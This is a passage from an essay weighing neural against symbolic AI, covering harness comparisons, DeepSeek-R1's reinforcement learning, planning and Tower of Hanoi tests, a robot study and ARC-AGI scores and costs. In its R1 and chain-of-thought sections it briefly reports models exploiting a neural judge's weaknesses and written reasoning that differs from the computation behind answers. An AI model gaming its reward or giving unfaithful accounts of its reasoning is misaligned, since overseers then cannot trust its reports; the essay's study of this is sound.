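Opus 5's results in the current version of Claude Code and in one from a year earlier differed by at most one task. This is weak evidence by itself, because a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Together with the larger comparison, though, it makes it hard to believe that Claude Code is good at programming because of the if-then rules in print.ts.

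Other studies have found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on business tasks in five harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was typically 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models and concluded that good harnesses help mainly by structuring how a model uses tools and controlling its exploration.

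Some of this variation is noise. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged system differed by up to 6 points, and most comparisons of harnesses use a single run. Some of it comes from faults that have little to do with reasoning. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode lost 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when an answer reached the length limit. In another example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

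But noise and faults probably don't explain everything. SWE-bench Verified has become easy for the best models. Opus 5.5 solved more than 90% of the larger set in every harness, which leaves little room for a good harness to help, so a 9.5-point gain on harder tasks could well be real. *Harness-Bench* (2026) also found that some models depend more on their harness than others do.

Even so, in studies that vary both the model and the harness, the choice of model affects scores more. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), twelve models in one harness differed by up to 16.8 points, while GPT-5.5 varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses and Claude Opus 4.7 by 7.2 points across three. This comparison slightly overstates the model's effect, because twelve scores will usually span a wider range than three or five. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) combined results from many benchmarks, adjusted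 for difficulty, and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses.

The choice of harness affects cost more reliably than accuracy. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Adding more symbolic code around a language model can evidently make it more expensive, whereas Marcus forecast in 2026 that neurosymbolic AI would be cheaper.

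All three harnesses share one symbolic component, a computer that runs whatever the model writes. When Liu and Han removed only Claude Code's file-editing tools, or only its command line, Opus 5 solved almost the same number of tasks. With neither, the model could describe a repair but not make one, so this kind of work requires some tool, however good the network is.

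## Do reasoning models show that a neural network alone is enough?

Reasoning models solve many hard problems without calling any outside software, which is strong evidence against the claim that networks would soon stop improving at reasoning. They are weaker evidence that a network needs no symbolic help, because simple programs graded their answers during training. They can also make mistakes when a task takes hundreds of exact steps, and a long dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, is largely about what those mistakes mean.

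### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its training method in unusual detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a language model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word of web pages and e-books. They turned it into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any reasoning written by people. For each question, training went like this:

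1. The model wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program gave each answer a reward. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the model's code on a set of test cases. Answers also earned a reward for keeping to the required format.
3. The training algorithm compared the 16 rewards and changed the weights so that the better answers became more likely and the worse ones less likely.

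The size of the push depends on an answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Leaving the format reward aside, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Other groups give other values:

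| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the model rarely gets the question right, and the model learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so the algorithm also reinforces any bad steps in a chain of thought that reaches a correct answer. It also limits how much each update can change the model, to keep training stable.

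R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of several answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew longer without being asked for, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

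R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, so the examples from people made little difference to its performance in mathematics.

### Where the symbols were

When R1 answers a question, a single neural network generates the text. Its design has no symbols beyond those in any transformer, and it could not use a calculator or a search engine.

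Symbolic methods did play a part in training, because fixed rules and test programs supplied the rewards. Guo and colleagues chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses. They think reinforcement learning needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. They say that applying it to tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can tell good from bad, remains an open problem. An advocate of symbolic AI can fairly point out that reinforcement learning works best where a symbolic check exists.

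But these checks supplied very little of the content of the model's solutions. In mathematics, the program only compared the model's final answer with the known correct one. It didn't provide correct steps or identify where the model had gone wrong. The code tests did more, since they ran whole programs, but they didn't write any code either. R1 is therefore a good counterexample to the built-in claim, though not to the looser view that progress needs symbols somewhere.

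### Is a chain of thought symbol manipulation?

One could still argue that reasoning models work by manipulating symbols, because a chain of thought is made of them. The model writes "x = 14", then reads it back and uses it in the next line. This is very close to the pencil-and-paper reasoning that Rumelhart, Hinton and others called real symbol processing in 1986.

The argument is right that a chain of thought uses explicit symbols, but wrong that it applies exact rules to them. The operations are learned and approximate, so a reasoning model writing out a multiplication can write that 9 × 4 is 35 and carry on. This fits the 1986 account better than it fits Marcus's operations over variables.

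The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found discrepancies between models' reasoning and their final answers, including "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". Models can also multiply three-digit numbers without writing any steps, so some of the computation clearly isn't written down. When DeepSeek's researchers rewarded their model for keeping to one language instead of mixing languages, its performance fell slightly, which suggests that training had shaped the text to be useful to the network rather than to a human reader.

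Models still do far better at long multiplication when they write out the steps, so the text does contribute to the answer. But part of the case for symbolic systems was that people could inspect the steps behind an answer and so judge whether to trust it. A chain of thought appears to allow the same inspection, though the steps it lists are not guaranteed to be the ones that produced the answer.

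### Planning tests from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Symbolic programs called planners do this by searching through the actions the rules allow. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group became the best-known critics of language models' planning. Their *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a standard set of tests. A typical task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

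These tasks were small, with at most five blocks and solvable in 16 steps or fewer, but the language models of the time could not solve them reliably. The models failed almost completely when researchers replaced meaningful names such as "block" and "stack" with random strings. This change doesn't affect a symbolic planner, because the rules are the same. Kambhampati's group argued that language models can't plan on their own but can help a system that contains a proper planner, which is a clear version of the advantage claim.

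*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first large reasoning model (LRM). The model did significantly better than earlier ones, which was the first sign that its new training method mattered for planning.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) followed the trend further by creating 360 new, much harder tasks in eight areas, including block stacking, lifts and deliveries. Some tasks needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, based on a version of the study that includes a 2026 model.

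| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best symbolic planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The random names are the more important test because they remove most of the clues a model could use to match a task to familiar text. Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised four of the eight areas from their structure alone, so its training may have helped it there. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with meaningful names.

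The planner keeps some advantages. It had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core and often needed only seconds, while the language models ran on large clusters of expensive chips. It was also much better in some areas, such as the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where it solved 31 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 when the tasks used meaningful names. When a task asks for the shortest possible plan, symbolic planners can guarantee that they have found it, and no language model can. The planning results therefore still support the claim that symbolic methods are cheaper to run and more dependable for this kind of work, but they refute the claim that neural networks can't do it.

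### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is recursive. The player moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, then moves the others back on top of it. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Five disks need at least 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

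In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published tests of reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out every move without tools, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to zero with a few more. Near this point they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

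Marcus called the results "a knockout blow for LLMs". He argued that a model's success with four disks could mislead people into thinking it had found a general solution.

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which was written largely by the language model Claude Opus. Marcus has dismissed it as an error-ridden joke, and Lawsen did have to correct some of its calculations. But it was plainly right to object that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another of its puzzles, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases and pointed out that models were already failing with three pairs, a version which can be solved in 11 crossings.

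Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks but not 13, and Lawsen concedes that the failures started well before that. Lawsen attributes these earlier failures to models choosing to stop, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early can't explain all the failures, because Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255.

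Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compared it to using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The reply is fair, but the result still helps to locate the problem. The models could state a correct general method but couldn't carry it out hundreds of times in a row.

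### Small errors in long solutions

As with carrying errors in long additions, independent slips multiply, so even a very low error rate can produce a sudden collapse. If each move is correct with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution with n disks is p to the power of 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 1% error rate per move | 0.1% error rate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
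| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets 1% of moves wrong goes from usually solving the puzzle to almost never solving it with three more disks, although it is no worse at any single move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. The models received a simple rule for choosing each move, and the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed, in a pattern that fitted small random errors accumulating.

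This weakens the common inference from such tests that an abrupt collapse indicates pattern matching. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) makes that inference because it assumes that a model that truly reasons would get worse gradually. But the paper also gives the formula above, which predicts an abrupt collapse whatever causes the errors.

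Random slips don't explain every failure, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves in the river puzzle, yet it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect this is because larger river puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit Marcus's view that networks do badly far from their training data.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found both kinds of error. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing them only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, so asking several times and taking a majority vote can fix most slips. In a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, most moves were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more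 likely, because the wrong answer wins the vote.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model look eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed, and by combining predictions that started from different positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 checkers a side, which takes 195 moves, whereas voting on single moves failed beyond 11 checkers a side. The difficult moves also differed from model to model, so they aren't a fixed limit of neural networks. But ordinary code split up the task, passed on the position and counted the votes, so the whole system was not a neural network alone.

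The evidence on newer models is mixed. Utsho and colleagues tested nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and found that accuracy still dropped suddenly, often by more than half. The strongest models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. The planning tests are more encouraging. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved 34 of 45 block-stacking tasks without tools, compared with 29 for Scorpion Maidu. Corrêa and colleagues also report that GPT-5 wrote one valid 1,729-step plan for a set of lifts, which is more steps than the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi needs. This shows that a few hundred steps was not a fixed limit, though one long plan doesn't prove that a model is reliable.

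### A robot that stacks blocks

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), the Tufts University robotics study, returned to the puzzle with a simulated robot arm and coloured blocks. It compared a hybrid with π0, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Marcus said the study "very much vindicates" the Apple paper.

The hybrid divides the work. Neural networks locate the blocks and control the arm, and a symbolic planner decides which block goes where. The planner relies on a rule with variables. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the system, writes it roughly like this:

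To move a from b to c: a is on b, nothing is on a or c, and c is larger than a.

Afterwards: a is on c, and nothing is on b.

A symbolic program derived this rule from 50 demonstrations of stacking, in which people had labelled the actions. The hybrid therefore learned its rules rather than having them written by hand, although its designers had built in the language for expressing them.

Duggan and colleagues trained π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. They also trained a second version to follow instructions one at a time, and gave it a perfect plan. The rows marked "expected" below show how often each system would win if winning depended only on its success rate on a single move. Those rows are not from the study.

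| | π0 on its own | π0 with a perfect plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks (7 moves), expected | 38% | 3% | 93% |
| Three blocks, actual | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks (15 moves), expected | 12% | Under 0.1% | 86% |
| Four blocks, actual | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy used in training, megajoules | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

With three blocks, the expected and actual results are very close. The hybrid won mainly because it was better at picking up blocks and putting them down, not because π0 didn't know what to do next. Duggan and colleagues also report that π0 failed mostly by missing its grip or its target. The perfect plan didn't help either, which suggests that planning wasn't the main problem.

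The four-block game is better evidence for Marcus. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the movements they had learned for three blocks, even when the instructions called for a different first move. The hybrid applied the same rule to four blocks, as a rule with variables should allow.

The comparison provides little evidence about reasoning models, since π0 isn't one. Duggan and colleagues did ask GPT-5 to plan the games from pictures, and 84% of its plans were optimal, while the rest were invalid. If GPT-5 replaced the symbolic planner in the hybrid, the robot might win about 80% of the three-block games (0.84 × 0.95), far more than π0 did. This rough estimate suggests that much of the hybrid's lead came from its separately trained movement skills. The symbolic planner would still be the better choice here, because its plans follow the rules and GPT-5 took about a minute per plan.

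The energy figures are the study's strongest support for hybrids. The hybrid saved energy in training, which took 34 minutes instead of more than a day and a half, and it used about a tenth as much energy to play a three-block game. Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers, says in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* that rules limit the trial and error needed during learning. That is a plausible reason to prefer a hybrid when the rules of a job are simple and known in advance, as they often are in a factory.

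### Was reinforcement learning the scaling that critics doubted?

When Marcus wrote in 2022 that scaling might be near a point of diminishing returns, he was discussing larger models trained on more text. Reasoning models don't refute that claim, because they improved through reinforcement learning. It left R1-Zero's number of weights unchanged, and the new data were questions with checkable answers, not more text to predict. If anything, a fivefold improvement from a new training method suggests that predicting text had left a lot of room for improvement.

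The two are hard to separate completely, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. Guo and colleagues think their original model had most of its potential for reasoning before reinforcement learning, because its training text included a lot of mathematics and code. Some of that text also contained answers by OpenAI's models. Shojaee and colleagues found some support for this view. On one set of mathematics problems, ordinary models solved about as many as reasoning models did when both could make repeated attempts with the same total amount of text. But the reasoning models were clearly ahead on harder competition problems and moderately difficult puzzles.

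The claim that progress would stall was about neural networks without explicit symbols, however people trained them, so a narrow definition of scaling doesn't support it. In the same year, Marcus described deep learning on its own as the wrong tool for reasoning. R1 uses only deep learning when it answers, and it reasons far better than the model it was trained from.

Reasoning models also don't support the prediction that more text and larger networks would be enough. GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, and Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause of the improvement is training aimed specifically at reasoning. Hinton said in 2020 that neural networks would need several conceptual breakthroughs, and he can reasonably count this training as one.

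## What do the ARC puzzles show about program search and neural networks?

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. He expected that solving them would probably require searching through explicit programs, with basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space built in. Language models now solve nearly all of the first two sets of puzzles, and as far as anyone knows, nobody built that knowledge into them. Purely symbolic search solves far fewer, but at a tiny fraction of the cost.

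### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. Someone who plays chess well had to learn it, so we can infer that they could learn other things too. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its designers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or extra training data. He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. In simplified form:

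intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is roughly how much the test differs from the practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, and both start with priors worth 10 units. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, the first is five times as intelligent, because its priors and experience total 20 units and the other's total 100.

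By this definition, a high score alone does not show intelligence, because the measure also accounts for how much experience the system has had. A language model is trained on trillions of words, which gives it an enormous amount of experience. Chollet tried to limit this advantage by giving every puzzle a different rule, so that practice on some would help little with the others.

### A worked example

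An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, 3.3 pairs on average. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 squares, in ten colours. In the original version, the solver had three attempts to get the output grid's size and every square right.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version with a single row, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square:

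| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R . . . B` | `. . . R B` |
| Example 2 | `B . . R .` | `B R . . .` |
| Test | `. R . . . . B` | ? |

A program search generates candidate rules as short programs, runs each one on the examples and discards those that fail. "Move red three squares to the right" and "move red to the fourth square" both work for the first example but not the second. "Move red towards blue until they touch" works for both examples, so the search applies it to the test and gets `. . . . . R B`.

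Program search is difficult because the number of candidate programs grows rapidly with their length. A language with 50 basic operations has 2,500 two-step programs but about 15.6 billion six-step programs. Narrowing the choice to five plausible operations at each step leaves only 15,625 six-step programs. Designers can narrow the choice by selecting the language's operations well, or a neural network can learn which ones to try.

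In Chollet's sketch of a solver, the designers would first create a small programming language whose operations express what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth and which covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The solver would then search for programs in this language that fit the examples, and prefer simple ones. Chollet argued that general AI systems should "hard-code" core knowledge, which is close to the frameworks Marcus and Davis wanted to build in.

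He therefore made both the built-in claim and the advantage claim, though he hedged the second. He wrote that a solver "may" take this form and that ARC was "perhaps" best understood as a test of program search. He was firmer about neural networks, writing that, to the best of his knowledge, no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could approach the puzzles.

### Five years of slow progress

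Program search did better than neural networks at first. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did no better for years. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, a post from December 2024, reports that the best of them scored 18% on puzzles where people easily score 85%.

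Chollet deserves credit for the ARC puzzles, which gave some of the best evidence that more text and more weights were not enough by themselves. Companies made language models vastly larger between 2019 and 2024, and the models still failed puzzles that most people find easy.

The same post describes a hybrid that did much better. A neural network, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote Python programs for each puzzle. Python executed them exactly and checked the results against the examples, and the model then revised the most promising programs. The hybrid scored 53.6%, about three times the score of the best language models alone.

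But a method without explicit programs did about equally well. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second set of puzzles, reports that a team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. The team relied mainly on further training a language model on the examples in each test puzzle. The two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable. Both methods adapted to each puzzle, and this may have mattered more than whether the result was a program.

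### Was o3 searching through programs?

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beat both. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the contests, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the model on the public training puzzles, which the rules of the test allow.

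The cost was high but uncertain. Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. A later estimate for the same setting was $200 per puzzle. Multiplying these per-puzzle figures by 172 gives a range of about $2,900 to $34,400 per puzzle for the expensive setting.

Chollet called the result a breakthrough and suggested that o3 worked by searching through programs written in natural language. On this reading, a chain of thought is a program because it lists the steps for solving the puzzle, which the model carries out as it writes them. He speculated that o3 explored many chains of thought, guided by some kind of evaluator, much as a chess or Go program explores possible moves.

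Part of this can be checked, because OpenAI's engineers would know whether o3 compared many candidate chains of thought with the help of a separate evaluator. We can't tell from the scores. They rose with extra computing power, as they would in a search, but so would the scores of a model that simply answered many times and took the most common answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes a single chain of thought, which suggests that this kind of reasoning doesn't generally require comparing candidates with a separate evaluator.

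The rest of the reading is almost impossible to refute. If any written sequence of steps counts as a program, and trying one idea after another counts as a search, then every reasoning model does program search, and so does a person thinking aloud. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper uses the term "search" nearly this broadly, listing "chain-of-thought synthesis" alongside symbolic program synthesis as two kinds of it.

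The reading also differs from Chollet's 2019 proposal, which called for a specially designed language with core knowledge written into its operations. English was not designed for the puzzles, and o3 learned it from text. So o3's success supports his view that a solver has to work out something new for each puzzle, but counts against his view that people must first build in the vocabulary.

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman kept the earlier search method of writing, testing and revising, but searched through plain English instructions instead of Python programs. This scored 79.6% on the first set of puzzles, at $8.42 per puzzle. No interpreter can run English, so the language model had to follow the instructions itself. Better models were available by then, so the switch to English may not explain the whole improvement, but exact code was clearly not essential.

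### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

The second set, ARC-AGI-2, was designed partly to resist brute-force search. Case and Danger explain that its designers removed the puzzles that such search could solve, and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. Even so, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

The *ARC-AGI-2* paper reports a score of 3% for o3. The model's success on the first set of ARC puzzles evidently did not carry over to harder combinations of rules, which fits the old complaint that neural networks are weak at compositional generalization.

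Searching for Python programs did no better at first. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work that ended with a score of 1.67%. Berman's English instructions reached 29.4%, a record at the time. ARC Prize reports that by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, at $2.20 per puzzle.

Adding a search to a language model still helped a great deal in early 2026. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran the same evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, around several models:

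| Model | Alone | With search | Cost per puzzle with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |

These gains are large, and the comparison is fair because the model stays the same within each row. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, the search reached 95% at $8.71 per puzzle. Imbue was testing its own product, but the results fit the advantage claim well.

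The advantage didn't last long. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Nine months earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro had needed an added search to score that high, but Astra apparently didn't need one. This is the pattern Sutton described, in which extra structure helps until a more capable general method catches up. It is only one case, though, and search could still make a given score cheaper to reach.

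Smaller systems improved almost as quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. Contest entries have to run offline, so they can't call a large commercial model. Faisal credits the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, which leaves open how much each contributed.

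A correct grid also doesn't prove that a system has found the rule. In the worked example, a system could get the test right by putting red in the second-to-last square whenever blue is in the last one, but it would fail if blue were above red. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the first set of puzzles to examine whether a system that solves a puzzle can reuse the same rule in closely related cases.

### Games without instructions

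ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with human players, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

The best models did terribly at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models score 0.43% and 0.18%. Later results depend heavily on the setup:

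| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's adapted setup kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off.

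Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest level, far above its best score with the standard setup. The adapted runs were also cheaper. The best score cost about $19,000 with the adapted setup and $26,000 with the standard one.

Neither setup gives the neural network a rule, a planner or a list of core knowledge. The 100% score is therefore about as relevant to the dispute about symbols as the 70.3% score, although the standard setup is better for comparing companies. In both setups, a neural network solved unfamiliar problems without symbolic tools, which favours the opponents of hybrids. Companies could have trained on similar games after March, but the games in the main test were not public.

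Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers, because it measures experience with the new task, but it still leaves out everything the model learned in training.

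Advocates of symbols found something to like in how Astra played. In one game, its notes included this plan for changing the lengths of some coloured mechanisms:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

Astra made up its own shorthand notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building and manipulating symbolic models of the world. He added that the key question was how robust this ability was.

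He has a good case that explicit symbols are useful for hard reasoning. But the notes are evidence against the claim that symbols must be built in, since the network invented and interpreted the symbols itself, much as Rumelhart, Hinton and their colleagues described people doing with pencil and paper. It also isn't clear how much the notation contributed. A simple test would be to have Astra write its notes in ordinary sentences and see whether its score fell.

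When Astra could also run code, it wrote its own symbolic software. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The finished system is a hybrid, but the network designed the symbolic part. Tools that people design in advance may be less useful. According to ARC Prize, one prizewinning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest got its best score with all of its extra components switched off.

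### AlexNot and the cost of an answer

AlexNot, Case and Danger's purely symbolic system, is much closer to what Chollet imagined in 2019. It changes a population of candidate programs and keeps the ones that are shortest and make the fewest errors. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide what it tries. People can read every step of its reasoning.

AlexNot spends about 30 seconds of processor time on each puzzle. Its score and its cost point in opposite directions:

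| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (symbolic) | 13.33% | $0.000035 | $0.0003 |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner (neural) | 24.03% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (neural) | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Imbue's search | 95% | $8.71 | $9.17 |

The last column is the cost per correct answer, calculated as the cost per puzzle divided by the score. The systems weren't all tested on the same puzzles, but the differences in cost are so large that this hardly matters. A correct answer from NVARC cost about 3,000 times as much as one from AlexNot, and a correct answer from Gemini with a search cost about 35,000 times as much.

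The other 87% of the puzzles could cost much more to solve, though. With 50 operations and no guidance, each extra step in a program makes the search 50 times longer. Three more steps would raise the cost from $0.000035 to about $4.40, which is more than Opus 4.5 costs. AlexNot's search is guided, so its costs should grow more slowly, but nobody will know by how much until it solves harder puzzles.

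Very small neural networks make a better comparison than the large commercial models. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, at a cost of less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public puzzles. The same approach got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half AlexNot's score, so built-in knowledge seems to help when computing power and data are scarce. By December 2026, however, a network with 76 million weights had reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, also without starting from a language model.

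Case and Danger don't call for AI to return to symbols alone, and the 31.53% that AlexNot and NVARC scored together on the contest leaderboard shows why. If each system did as well there as it had separately, their scores would add up to 37.4%, so both would have solved the same puzzles in roughly 6% of cases. Most of the puzzles AlexNot solved would then be ones NVARC missed. That is a real advantage for a hybrid and takes almost no extra resources, although a year after NVARC, the winner scored nearly three times as high as the combination.

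Chollet's formula can't determine whether AlexNot or Astra is more intelligent. AlexNot has little experience but a lot of hand-written knowledge for its size, while Astra has immense experience and far more skill. To compare them, someone would have to measure hand-written knowledge and experience on a single scale. Chollet thought it generally impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar priors.

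## Do AI systems that prove theorems vindicate the prediction?

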